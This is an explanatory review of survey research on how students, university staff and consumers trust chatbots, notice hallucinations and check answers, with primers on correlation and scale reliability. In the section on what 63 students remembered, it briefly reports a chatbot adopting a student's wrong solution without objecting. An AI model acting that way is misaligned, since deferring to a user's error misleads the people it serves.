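# Trust in Chatbots, Experienced Hallucinations and Verification among Students, University Staff and Consumers

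## Background: why trust, errors and checking are studied together

General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict the next word. People use these chatbots for study, work and other purposes, and some of the answers are false. Researchers have surveyed students, university staff and consumers, mostly in 2024 and 2025, to find out whether users who notice false answers trust the chatbot less and whether they check its answers more.

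A student who asks a chatbot for sources may get a reference that looks right, with the title of a real article and the correct conference, but lists the wrong authors and a starting page that matches no paper in the proceedings. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of citation errors in computing education research, reproduces a reference with exactly these faults from the published literature. Sometimes the work does not exist at all. Maguire, writing from a university library in *What is an AI hallucination?* (2026), reports that staff there often see students looking for such books and articles.

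After noticing a chatbot's error, a student must decide whether to trust its next answer and whether to check it. These decisions don't always match. A student who still thinks well of the chatbot may look up every reference from then on because a fake one could lower their grade, while another who has lost all faith in it may paste in the next answer unread when a deadline is close. Researchers therefore ask about trust and checking separately, and how closely the two are related remains an open question.

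### What a hallucination is

The student's bad reference is usually called a hallucination. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (Hannig, Trappen and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination as content that appears plausible but is factually wrong or inconsistent with what the user supplied. The paper reports a German university survey that measured trust, caution and noticed errors together.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give examples of both kinds in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three language models, none of which searched the web, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT (GPT-4o) answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning". DeepSeek and Llama gave other titles, universities and years. All three titles were wrong. The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. In ten trials it answered 2 or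 3, although the word was in the question and has only one D.

The edges of the term are blurry. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) has a good hard case: a user supplies a passage according to which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, asks where Holmes lives, and gets the reply that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true of the world and contradicts the passage. On Hannig and colleagues' wording it counts as a hallucination, though plenty of users would not call it a mistake. (A survey, in any case, can only pick up the false answers that users noticed.)

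People miss hallucinations mostly because the wording gives no warning. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) explains how a model can write fluently and still get facts wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model learns them well. A person's birthday follows no pattern, so if it appears once in the training text, or never, nothing else in the text helps to predict it. The paper proves, in a simplified setting, that the hallucination rate after the first stage of training should be at least the share of facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, for example, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training reduces such errors, but most of the tests developers use to compare models give no credit for "I don't know",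 so a model that guesses scores better than one that abstains.

When a human author writes clumsily, they often have a shaky grasp of the subject too, so readers learn to treat clumsy writing as a warning sign. Chatbots can write fluently even when they are wrong, so their readers don't get that warning. The problem is especially bad for citations because, as *GhostCite* (2026) points out, they follow a rigid template, which a model can fill with an invented article as easily as with a real one.

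Numbers can have the same effect. In *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, Illingworth (2026) describes asking the chatbot Claude to summarize a study and reading that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The study had nothing to do with memory, which Illingworth knew only because he had written it. He remarks that a figure like 27% makes a sentence feel checked. He adds that invented references have almost stopped appearing in his own use, and that he now sees summaries that claim more than their sources do. This is one researcher's experience, but if it is common, errors are becoming rarer and harder to spot, and what people said in 2024 about the errors they had noticed may not apply to the chatbots of late 2026.

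### Trust, reliance and checking

Most of this research takes its idea of trust from *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of how people work with autopilots, ship navigation systems and industrial controllers. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, which may be a machine, will help a person achieve a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. A student is in this situation when they want a good essay, cannot tell by looking whether a chatbot's reference is real, and stand to lose marks if it is not. Trust matters much less when someone asks a chatbot for a limerick, because they have little at stake.

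Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See borrow a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Trust is the attitude in this model. It guides reliance without fully determining it, because workload, self-confidence and the effort involved also affect whether a person who trusts a system actually uses it.

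Checking, or verification, means comparing a chatbot's answer with evidence from outside that answer before using it. Such evidence includes a library catalogue or the user's own knowledge of the subject. Asking the same chatbot again is a poor substitute. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) recounts a case from 2023 in which Alkaissi and McFarlane asked ChatGPT again about references it had made up and got the same nonexistent titles with new dates. Users can both check an answer and rely on it, as when a student looks up a reference, finds it and cites it.

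By Lee and See's standard, a student's trust in a chatbot should match what the chatbot can do. They call this match calibration and draw it as a diagonal line on a graph, with the system's capability along the bottom and the person's trust up the side. Overtrust lies above the line. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See call the area below the line distrust, and later writers, including Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, call it undertrust. In one case of it, some paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit.

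A fall in trust can therefore be good or bad. Some loss is an improvement if the student believed every reference the chatbot produced, but it has gone too far if the student no longer lets it correct punctuation. Lee and See use the word "specificity" for the degree to which trust attaches to a particular function. Chatbot users need a lot of it, because the same program may be excellent at rewording a paragraph and poor at recalling page numbers.

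They also distinguish between trust based on a system's performance, on the process by which it works, and on the purpose it was built for. An error that a user notices is evidence about performance. Someone who trusts a system only for its performance may therefore lose that trust quickly, while someone who also trusts the provider's motives has another reason to keep trusting it.

### How the three might affect one another

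This leads to two expectations. Noticing errors should lower trust, because an error is evidence that the system performs badly. Lower trust should increase checking, because a person who doubts an answer has more reason to look it up. In *Verification Without Distrust*, Pyae (2026) describes the idea that more trust means less verification as the dominant logic of the field, and traces it to the work on automation.

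Lee and See note that people may monitor highly trusted automation less often. But their account is mainly about reliance, and applying it to chatbots requires assuming that looking up a chatbot's answer is much like monitoring an autopilot. Pyae gives a reason to doubt this. In many of the older settings, users could not verify a recommendation at the moment of decision, whereas a chatbot user can look up a fact quickly. When checking is that quick, people might do it out of habit, however much they trust the chatbot.

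Noticing errors might also lead people to check a chatbot's answers without changing how much they trust it. For example, a student may simply learn that references need looking up.

Each of these links could run in reverse. Trust could affect how many errors people notice, since people who trust a system look less closely. Lee and See observe that trust may therefore keep growing despite occasional faults. Checking could also affect how many errors people notice, because people who look things up find more mistakes. And checking could raise trust if the answers prove correct or lower it if they don't.

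This makes survey results hard to interpret. People who have noticed many errors will report less trust if errors lower trust, but also if trusting people overlook errors. Effects can also cancel out. If distrustful users check more, and checking then rebuilds their trust because most answers turn out to be right, a survey could find no relation between trust and checking even though both effects are real.

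### Reading the numbers

The evidence on these links comes largely as correlations. The correlation coefficient, r, runs from −1 to 1 and expresses how closely two measures rise and fall together along a straight line. Take five users who rate their trust at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and who noticed 5, 3, 4, 1 and 2 errors last month. The formula is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x is a person's trust, y is the number of errors, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, both 3 here. The top comes to −8 and the bottom to 10, so r = −0.8: more errors, less trust, with some exceptions. Correlations between attitudes in real surveys are usually much weaker. An r of −0.3 is quite respectable, and squaring it shows how much it leaves unexplained: 0.09, so that a straight line accounts for 9% of the variation in either measure. An r of zero rules out a straight-line trend in the sample, though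 not a curved one.

The correlation r varies from sample to sample, and a confidence interval indicates how uncertain an estimate is as a result. If a survey of 100 people yields r = −0.30, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.47 to −0.11. If researchers drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true correlation in the population. With 400 people and the same r, the interval narrows to between −0.39 and −0.21. If the survey of 100 people instead yielded r = −0.05, the interval would run from −0.24 to 0.15. This range includes both zero and −0.2, so the researchers would not have detected a correlation, but they could not rule out a modest negative one. The interval accounts only for chance in who happened to answer, and not for bias from, for example, recruiting everyone from a forum for programmers.

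Cronbach's alpha concerns the questions themselves. Researchers often measure trust with several items and average them, which makes sense only if the items vary together. Alpha, which normally lies between 0 and 1, expresses how consistently they do. For k items with equal spread and an average correlation of c between them,

α = kc / (1 + (k − 1)c)

Four trust items with an average correlation of 0.5 give an alpha of 0.80, which most researchers would accept. If the average correlation is 0.2, alpha drops to 0.50, which most would consider too low. A high alpha does not prove that the items measure trust, since four rewordings of "I like this chatbot" would also have a high alpha. Alpha cannot be calculated for a single question.

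Inconsistent measures matter here because noise tends to weaken correlations, as Pyae notes of single-question measures. Suppose the true correlation between trust and checking is −0.40, and take alpha as a rough guide to how much of each score is signal. If the trust scale has an alpha of 0.8 and the checking scale 0.5, the observed correlation will average −0.40 × √(0.8 × 0.5), or about −0.25. A weak correlation may therefore mean that trust and checking are only weakly related, or that the questionnaire measured them poorly.

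### What a single survey cannot show

In a cross-sectional survey, each person answers only once. Researchers can compare people with one another, but they cannot show that anyone became more or less trusting.

The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose every noticed error lowers a person's trust by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. An occasional user starts at 3.0, notices one error and ends at 2.8. A heavy user starts at 4.5, because people who like a tool use it more, notices five errors and ends at 3.5. A researcher who measures trust only at the end will find that the person who noticed more errors trusts the chatbot more, even though errors lowered trust in both people.

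Researchers can address this by surveying the same people repeatedly to measure change, or by running an experiment that exposes a randomly chosen group to errors to measure their effect. It is easier to ask people directly whether hallucinations have affected their trust, as Ryser and colleagues did, but the answers then depend on how well people remember their earlier trust, which nobody recorded at the time.

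## What trust in a chatbot means and how surveys measure it

Researchers measure trust in very different ways. Some ask people whether they agree or disagree with a single statement, some ask for a score out of ten, and some average the answers to eleven items. So the same student could easily appear trusting in one survey and doubtful in another.

### The parts of trust

Many trust questionnaires draw on a model of trust within organisations that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman published in 1995. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, and they trace it to three beliefs about that party: that it is skilled in the relevant area (ability), that it keeps to principles the trusting person accepts (integrity), and that it wishes that person well, apart from any profit motive (benevolence).

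According to Lee and See, people's trust in a machine depends on its performance, process and purpose. For ChatGPT, performance includes whether the references it gives exist. Process concerns whether predicting likely words is a suitable way to do the task, and purpose concerns whether its makers built it to help users or mainly to keep them subscribed.

Users may not distinguish between all three parts of trust. In 2023, Choung and colleagues built an eleven-item scale on the three parts and found that answers about benevolence and integrity grouped together, separate from those about competence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), an experiment on whether a chatbot's supposed nationality affects how well it persuades, used the same scale and also rejected the three-part version. Its two subscales had alphas of 0.94 and 0.95, but these are less impressive than they look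 because two of the benevolence items had very similar wording.

These beliefs are about trustworthiness, which differs from trust. A student can believe ChatGPT is accurate and still be unwilling to depend on it for a dissertation. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) recommend that researchers measure the two separately. They criticise a popular questionnaire by Jian and colleagues (2000) for mixing them. Its item "The system has integrity" is about trustworthiness, "I can trust the system" is about trust, and "I am familiar with the system" is about neither, since a person can trust something they have never used.

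### How users arrive at a judgement

The same paper introduces the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which describes how what a system is really like shapes what people think of it. The model starts with facts about the system, such as the share of its references that exist. The system's actual trustworthiness is how well those facts meet a particular person's standards for a particular task. A chatbot that gets 85% of dates right may be good enough for someone writing a pub quiz but not for a historian. Survey answers therefore can't all be judged against a single correct level of trust in ChatGPT.

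Nobody can observe actual trustworthiness directly, so people go by cues, which are pieces of evidence about the system. How accurate their judgement turns out to be depends on four things. Take the student with the fake reference:

- **Relevance** is how closely a cue tracks the system's real quality. A reference that doesn't exist is highly relevant to whether the chatbot can supply references. The chatbot's friendly tone is not.
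- **Availability** is whether the user can get at the cue. Here they can, through the library catalogue. Details of the training data would also be relevant, but users rarely have them.
- **Detection** is whether the user picks the cue up. The student who never searches for the reference never learns that it is fake.
- **Utilisation** is what the user makes of it. One student concludes that the chatbot is bad at references, another that it is bad at everything, and another that they worded the question poorly.

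A chatbot's perceived trustworthiness consists of what the user thinks it does well, what they think it does badly, and what they are unsure about. Users trust the chatbot once what they think it does well passes a threshold, which is lower for people with a trusting disposition. Whether they act on an answer also depends on the stakes, so a student who trusts ChatGPT may still refuse to copy a dosage from it.

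Errors are thus one cue among many, and their timing matters. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which errors at the start of an interaction weighed more than later ones. They also cite research in which lay people gave more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale tests. A student who finds a fake reference in their first week may end up more sceptical than one who finds the same reference after six good months. A survey that measures only how many errors people have noticed would not distinguish between these students.

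Some cues that influence trust have little to do with accuracy. Hannig and colleagues used the model to predict that students and staff would trust a chatbot more if it carried their university's logo. In spring 2025 they did rate the university's chatbot above ChatGPT, at 3.60 against 3.08 out of 5, although its default model, GPT-4o, also ran ChatGPT. The two chatbots differed in other ways too, so the logo may not explain the higher rating.

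Labels meant to tell users how confident a chatbot is in its answer can mislead them. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight American chatbot users about such labels in March 2025. Some took a percentage as the chance the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right, and others as the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

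The model is a framework rather than a tested theory, and Schlicker's team leave open how people weigh and combine cues. But it helps separate misplaced trust from unreasonable trust, which are often confused. A student who has looked up fifty references from a chatbot and found them all real has good grounds for trusting the next one. If that one is fake, their trust was misplaced but not unreasonable, and researchers who label them "overtrusting" in a survey are blaming them for missing a cue they never had.

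### What the questionnaires capture

The most thorough instrument here is the Trust in AI Scale, which covers ability, integrity, transparency, unbiasedness, vigilance and global trust. (Choung's scale has the same name.) In *Development and validation of the Trust in AI Scale (TAIS)*, Wischnewski, Doebler and Krämer (2025) started with 57 items, cut them to 30 after a study of 883 people, and tested the result on another 1,204. They found that older scales correlated mainly with global trust and much less with the specific parts, especially vigilance. A short general scale may therefore miss vigilance, but a trust score that includes vigilance will be related to checking partly because the two overlap in meaning.

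Thirty items are a lot to ask about each of two chatbots, so Hannig and colleagues took four, one each for global trust, purpose, process and performance, and averaged them. This makes it harder for one part of trust to dominate the score. It also produces modest alphas, 0.59 for the university's chatbot and 0.71 for ChatGPT, roughly what one should expect from items chosen to cover different things. With one item per part, the researchers can't say much about which part is responsible for a low average.

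Pyae used the single item "I generally trust the chatbot's answers", with five possible responses. The item is quick and is about trust itself rather than the reasons for it. But because of the word "generally", respondents have to average over everything they use a chatbot for. Nearly half (47.1%) chose the midpoint. Some of these people may have been lukewarm about all its answers, some may have trusted it for certain tasks and not others, and some may have had no opinion.

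A rating out of ten has finer steps, but its middle scores are just as ambiguous. Pollsters can also ask the same question about other sources, which makes the scores easier to interpret. For example, YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding* reports that people who use AI for fact-finding every day trust chatbots about as much as broadsheet newspapers.

Answers to a yes/no question are the easiest to report but lose the most information. People in the middle have to pick a side, and nobody knows which they would choose. In Pyae's survey, 36.6% agreed that they trusted the chatbot's answers. With a yes/no question, the share saying yes could have been anything from about 37% to 84%, depending on how people at the midpoint answered. Yes/no questions are also poor at detecting the effect of errors, because a student whose trust falls from very high to fairly high after seeing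 a fake reference will answer yes both times.

Adding survey items does not help if they concern different things. *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version* (2026), a study of dependence on language models, used an eight-item trust score from 0 to 80 that covers both factual accuracy and the handling of personal data. Someone who trusts the facts but worries about their data could score 40, the same as someone with moderate trust in both.

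Low trust may differ from distrust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues had 1,485 people watch trustworthy and untrustworthy AI systems and fill in a questionnaire designed to measure a single factor. The answers fitted two factors, trust and distrust, better than one. If this holds for chatbots, a user can both trust and distrust the same chatbot, and a single rating will not show both.

### General trust, and trust for a task

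Jim Duggan, a businessman in Alabama, used ChatGPT almost daily in 2024 to draft marketing emails, but he would never have asked it about the presidential election. "I just don't think AI produces truth," he said in ABC News' *Most Americans don't trust AI-powered election information*, adding that grammar and words were something concrete.

A user with a similar outlook might let a chatbot reword paragraphs but never believe a date it supplies. They would rate their trust at 5 out of 5 for rewording and 1 for dates. On Pyae's item they might choose 3, or 4 if they had just been editing, or 2 if they had just caught a wrong date. YouGov's question is about factual information, so they would give a low score and be counted among the people who don't trust AI. They could answer a yes/no question either way. A second user who would answer 3 for both tasks may give the same answer to a general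 question as the first, even though the first user's trust is probably much better calibrated.

This seriously complicates any attempt to relate trust to checking. The first user looks up every date but never checks a reworded sentence, so they check exactly when they don't trust the chatbot with the task. If everyone in a survey were like this, people would hardly differ in general trust or in general checking, and the correlation between the two would be close to zero. A weak correlation between people's overall scores can therefore occur even when trust and checking are strongly linked within each person.

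Some researchers ask about both trust and reliance. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) measures general trust in AI assistants for health information with eleven items, and asks how comfortable people are relying on a language model rather than a traditional search for each of five health tasks. Naming the alternative is a good idea because a person may doubt a chatbot and still prefer it to reading through search results.

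Trust in a single answer is narrower still. A user who knows that a chatbot is right 95% of the time still has to decide whether a particular answer is right. Warren and colleagues asked 5,151 people to rate an answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine before and after learning whether it was correct. Confidence labels and sources made a small difference to the first ratings but none to the second. People were sceptical of medical answers whatever the label, so trust in a single answer depends partly on the subject.

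Trust in the provider differs from all of these. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), Americans who distrusted AI companies to use AI responsibly outnumbered those who trusted them by 14 percentage points, but someone with a low opinion of OpenAI can still find ChatGPT excellent at grammar. Hannig and colleagues measured trust in the university separately, with three items. It correlated at 0.38 with trust in the university's chatbot and at 0.27 with trust in ChatGPT, which the university does not run. They suggest that some people may be more trusting of everything. If so, part of any general trust score reflects the respondent's disposition rather than the chatbot.

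### Trust by task among Edinburgh students

The most detailed evidence on how trust varies by task comes from *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025). They surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, 77 of them in computer science, and interviewed four. They define trust as "calibrated reliance", which mixes the attitude of trust with the behaviour of relying on the chatbot, but they asked students only to rate their trust from 1 to 5, both overall and for eleven tasks.

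The table gives the average rating for each task and its correlation with overall trust in ChatGPT. The correlations are Spearman's ρ, which works like r but uses the rank order of the answers.

| Task | Mean trust (1–5) | Correlation with overall trust (ρ) |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | 3.05 | −0.04 |
| Explaining | 3.02 | 0.14 |
| Coding | 3.01 | 0.09 |
| Editing | 2.94 | 0.06 |
| Gathering information | 2.86 | 0.23 |
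| Writing | 2.79 | 0.16 |
| Translating | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Generating ideas | 2.73 | 0.00 |
| Problem-solving | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| Entertainment | 2.22 | 0.13 |
| Supplying sources | 2.19 | 0.31 |

Students trusted ChatGPT least for sources, nearly a point below summarising. Bouyzourn and Birch think students trust ChatGPT most where they can easily verify its output. Tom, a computer science undergraduate, said he trusted it to debug code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". This explanation fits coding but not sources, since references are also easy to look up. Students may distrust the references because they have so often looked them up and found fakes. Verifiability also doesn't explain the low score for entertainment, where there is little to verify or lose. Perhaps some students took "trust" to mean thinking ChatGPT is good at a task.

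More surprisingly, the right-hand column shows that overall trust is almost unrelated to trust for most of the tasks, including summarising and coding, the two that students used ChatGPT for most. A student's overall trust score barely helps predict whether they trusted ChatGPT to summarise an article.

Bouyzourn and Birch emphasize the correlation for sources, the strongest in the column. They attribute it to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated systems, and suggest that students mistake confident wording for accuracy. The correlation is weak evidence for that claim. With 115 students, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.14 to 0.47, which easily includes the values for problem-solving and information gathering. These students also trusted ChatGPT less for sources than for anything else, which hardly suggests credulity. The correlation could equally arise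 because students who had caught fake references lowered their overall opinion of ChatGPT. That happened to Ishaan, a postgraduate in biomedical AI, who trusted ChatGPT to gather information until he looked up its references and found that they didn't exist.

Frequent users were more trusting. The 75 students who used ChatGPT more than once a week averaged 3.43 for overall trust, against 2.85 for the other 40 (p = .001), a gap of about two-thirds of a standard deviation. The 46 who said they understood how large language models work averaged 3.06, against 3.35 for those who didn't or weren't sure (p = .049). Students who were highly familiar with such models averaged about the same as the rest (3.21 against 3.25).

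The researchers then put all three characteristics into an ordinal logistic regression, which estimates how each one changes the odds of a higher trust rating while holding the others fixed. The coefficients were 1.14 for frequent use (p = .003), −0.90 for understanding (p = .044) and −0.56 for familiarity (p = .205). If each variable split the students into two groups, as in the comparisons of averages, frequent users had about three times the odds of a higher rating (e^1.14 ≈ 3.1, 95% interval 1.5 to 6.6), and students who said they understood the models had about 0.4 times the odds (95% interval 0.17 to 0.98). The interval for understanding barely excludes no effect, and understanding was self-reported rather than tested. Computer science students, who presumably know more on average, gave slightly higher trust ratings than the rest (3.29 against 3.11), but the difference was not statistically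 significant (p = .31).

Bouyzourn and Birch acknowledge that frequent use may build trust, or that students who trust ChatGPT may use it more. Students who were disappointed by it may also have stopped using it. In the interviews, Tom's trust grew as he checked answers and found them right or close enough, while Ishaan's shrank when he checked references.

The survey also included statements about seven qualities of ChatGPT, and responses to these together explained 43.9% of the variation in overall trust. Only two qualities clearly predicted trust when the regression included all seven: expertise (B = 0.34, p < .001) and ethical compliance, which the paper calls risk (B = 0.19, p = .017). So ability and something like integrity both matter to trust, much as Mayer's model would predict. Seeming human did not clearly increase trust, and it made Ella, a languages undergraduate, suspicious: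 "I feel like I'm being tricked."

### Why headline figures don't compare

*It Helps with Crap Lecturers and Their Low Effort* (Bikanga Ada, 2024) reports that in December 2023, 57.4% of 335 computing students at a British university distrusted the information ChatGPT gave them. In Pyae's survey, published in 2026, only 16.3% disagreed that they generally trusted a chatbot's answers. These figures are hard to compare because Bikanga Ada used a seven-point scale and asked about information, while Pyae used a five-point scale, asked about answers in general and recruited from online technology communities. The chatbots had also changed. Despite this level of distrust, 87.8% of the British students used ChatGPT every week.

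Surveys from the same year can differ just as much. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) puts trust at 50% among people in six countries who had seen AI-generated answers in search results. In Britain, one of the six, Workplace Journal's *Most Brits who use AI do not trust chatbots for work information* (2025) reported YouGov's figure as 14%, the share of all Britons who gave chatbots six or more out of ten as a source of factual information. The two figures differ in product, population and cut-off. Search answers usually come with links, which may not be true of chatbot answers. The 14% also excludes anyone who gave a five. Morning Consult asked Americans how much they trusted "AI" in general, so respondents might have been thinking of chatbots, driverless cars or the companies that make them.

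Comparisons within one survey are much safer because everyone answers the same question on the same scale, so groups can be compared without knowing exactly what each score means. Among Britons who used AI for fact-finding every day, 43% gave it a score of six or more, compared with 3% of those who had never used it.

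## What counts as an experienced hallucination

Researchers who survey people about hallucinations can count only the false answers that people remember noticing. Each user encounters only some of a chatbot's errors, depending on what they ask and how often. Users notice only some of these errors, and by the time they are surveyed, they have forgotten some of the ones they noticed.

A student might ask ChatGPT for ten references in October and get two that don't exist. If the student looks up five of the ten, finds one of the fakes and forgets it before a survey in March, they will report no hallucinations despite having encountered two and noticed one. A classmate who uses ChatGPT only to fix commas and has never encountered a hallucination will also report none, so the survey data can't distinguish the two students.

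People can notice fewer errors from a less accurate chatbot. Hannig and colleagues found that people noticed fewer hallucinations from their university's chatbot than from ChatGPT, although the university's chatbot gave more false answers in a small test.

### How checking changes the count

A simple model helps to show what goes into the number:

noticed errors = questions asked × error rate × chance of noticing

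Suppose two people each ask a chatbot 100 questions and get 5 false answers. Both notice 90% of the false answers they check. They also notice 10% of those they don't check, because a few are absurd enough to stand out. The careful user checks 60% of all answers, so their chance of noticing any given false answer is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, and they notice 2.9 of the 5 on average. The casual user checks 10%, so their chance is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and they notice 0.9 on average.

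The careful user will report about three times as many errors as the less careful one, even though the chatbot was equally error-prone for both and no error led either user to check more.

The number of errors people notice also depends on how much they use a chatbot. If the casual user asked 400 questions instead of 100, they would encounter 20 errors and notice 3.6, more than the careful user did, but miss over 16. To compare people fairly, researchers need to know roughly how many questions each person asked.

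### The survey questions, and some cases that test them

Hannig and colleagues found no validated scale for noticed hallucinations, so they put together three items, each with five responses from strong disagreement to strong agreement. In one, respondents rate whether they have noticed that the chatbot "makes up facts that do not correspond to reality". The researchers adapted two of the items from the AI Hallucination Potential scale by Christensen and colleagues and based the third on a published definition of hallucination. The words "I have noticed" tie the answer to respondents' own experience, whereas people can have an opinion about a chatbot's potential to hallucinate without ever having encountered an error.

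How strongly users agree that ChatGPT makes up facts does not show how many errors they have noticed. A careful user and a casual user could both strongly agree, since one invented fact is enough to make the statement true. Someone who has noticed ten errors in a year of heavy use might agree only mildly.

The alternative is to ask how often people noticed false answers in the past 30 days. This comes closer to a count and ties the responses to the model people were using that month. But it leaves out a student who caught a fake reference before that period and has distrusted the chatbot ever since, which is a serious omission in research on trust.

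With both kinds of question, respondents decide for themselves what a hallucination is, and some cases are hard.

A student reads in a chatbot's answer that a tomato is a berry and takes this for a hallucination, although it is botanically correct. The student will still report a hallucination, and researchers who see only a ticked box cannot tell that the chatbot was right. The student's trust may well fall just as it would after a real error.

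A chatbot that doesn't search the web may give an outdated fact, such as last year's tuition fee. The answer is plausible but wrong, so it counts as a hallucination under the definition that Hannig and colleagues use. Yet the fee was once correct and wasn't made up, so a respondent who takes the "makes up facts" item literally could be right to disagree with it.

A chatbot can also misread the prompt, for example by accurately summarizing a paper's results when a student asked for a summary of its methods. Dang and Nguyen, in *Student Attitudes and Skills in a World of AI Hallucinations*, call this an input-conflicting hallucination, a term they take from an earlier review. Most users would probably call it a bad answer rather than a hallucination. The same review also describes context-conflicting hallucinations, such as a person's name that changes partway through a text, and fact-conflicting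 ones, which contradict established knowledge.

Finally, people who know of hallucinations only from the news, for instance from a story about a lawyer who cited cases that didn't exist, have not experienced one. They may still agree that they have "noticed" ChatGPT making things up, because they have seen such stories.

Strictly defined, an experienced hallucination is a false output that the user noticed and reports. This definition excludes the tomato and news story cases but includes the tuition fee. It also includes the wrong summary if "false" covers answers that contradict the request. Researchers can apply these distinctions only if they ask people for examples.

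### What 63 students remembered

Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, put three open questions to 63 final-year computer engineering students at a single institution in autumn 2025. They asked what hallucinations the students had observed, how the students identify them, and whether the students know why they happen. One researcher coded the answers, and the other agreed with between 87% and 93% of the codes, depending on the question.

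Fifty-eight students gave meaningful answers to the request for examples, and 87 of their comments described what had gone wrong. Nearly a quarter of these were about references that were wrong or did not exist. The next most common problem was invented information, such as a scientist's biography with made-up details. Other students mentioned code that looked right but didn't run, attached files that the chatbot ignored, and a chatbot that went back to its original wrong solution after later ones failed. One student noticed that the chatbot would adopt a student's wrong solution without objecting.

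About 14% of the 87 comments were about answers that were incomplete, too general or irrelevant. These students evidently use "hallucination" more loosely than researchers do, since a vague answer is not necessarily false. If survey respondents do the same, some of the hallucinations they report are poor answers rather than false ones.

The percentages refer to comments, so a student who wrote a lot counts several times. Because the researchers asked everyone to describe an example, the results don't show how many students had noticed errors without being asked to think of one.

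The students made 96 usable comments on how they identify hallucinations. More than half (54%) described judging an answer by how it reads, that is, by whether it seems illogical, rambles, stays too general or gives no sources. The other 46% described some form of verification, but in 30% of those the student only went back to the same chatbot, for example to repeat the question or to ask how confident it was. Only about a third of the usable comments (0.46 × 0.70 ≈ 0.32) described comparing the answer with outside evidence, such as lecture slides or the result of running the code. Even this share may be an overestimate, because the students answered under their own names in an academic setting, where checking answers makes a good impression.

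Because hallucinations sound plausible, a student who looks only for illogical answers will catch only the least typical ones. Another student reasoned that if the answer changes each time the question is repeated, the model is probably guessing. That is sensible, but an answer that stays the same can also be wrong. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave GPT-5.1 screenshots of 20 basic mechanics questions, 100 times each. On two of them, it chose the same wrong option all 100 times.

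Shoufan and Esmaeil suspect that fake references and facts dominate the students' examples because they are easy to check. Flawed reasoning takes expertise to spot, so students may encounter it often without remembering any cases. In terms of the model, the chance of noticing an error depends on its type, so survey answers will mostly reflect the types that are easy to catch.

Fifty-two students tried to explain why hallucinations happen. Most blamed how chatbots generate text, and many of them said, correctly, that a language model predicts likely words. Students blamed the training data in twenty comments. Some thought a chatbot looks up answers in a database and invents something when it finds nothing, and others blamed bugs or badly written prompts.

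These beliefs could change how an error affects trust. A student who imagines a database with gaps may expect errors on obscure topics and worry less about familiar ones. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not measure trust, so nobody knows whether the students' trust followed this pattern.

### How many errors students catch

To estimate how likely people are to notice a hallucination, researchers have to show them answers that the researchers already know to be false. Dang and Nguyen, in *Distinguishing Fact from Fiction*, did this with 211 second-year economics and management students at a British business school. They describe the task in Innovation News Network's *Are we prepared for the looming shadow of AI hallucination?* For coursework, the students evaluated an answer to an econometrics question that ChatGPT 3.5 had written in August 2023. The task was worth 15% of the assessment grade, and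 students were told to judge the econometrics and ignore the style. Only 20% identified the error.

This figure is low for people who had course materials and time, and whose marks were at stake. It also suggests that the 90% in the invented example is too high for difficult errors. Checking increases the number of reported errors only to the extent that it works. If it caught only 20% of them, the careful user would notice 0.8 of the 5 errors and the casual user about 0.6.

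Students with strong grades and good writing and interpretive skills were better at finding the error, as were those who were more sceptical of AI. The last result is consistent with distrust leading people to notice more errors, and not only with noticing errors leading to distrust. But after feedback on the coursework, students who had missed the error did as well in the final exam as those who had found it.

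Two months after the coursework, Dang and Nguyen invited the students to take a survey and told a randomly chosen group how few of their classmates had found the error. Forty-three students replied. Dang and Nguyen write that the informed students were less confident that they could detect AI errors and more worried about hallucinations, but the paper's table shows the opposite. On a scale from 1 to 4, average confidence in the table is 3.35 for the informed students and 1.69 for the others, while average worry is 2.25 for the informed students and 3.69 for the others.

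Swapped column headings would explain the contradiction. They would also explain why the text lists 23 informed students and 20 uninformed ones while the table lists the reverse, although a note under the table gives the size of the uninformed group as 16. Because the numbers are inconsistent and only a fifth of the students replied, the experiment is weak evidence about how news of errors affects attitudes. Both groups wanted more training on AI (3.31 and 3.35), regardless of which column is which.

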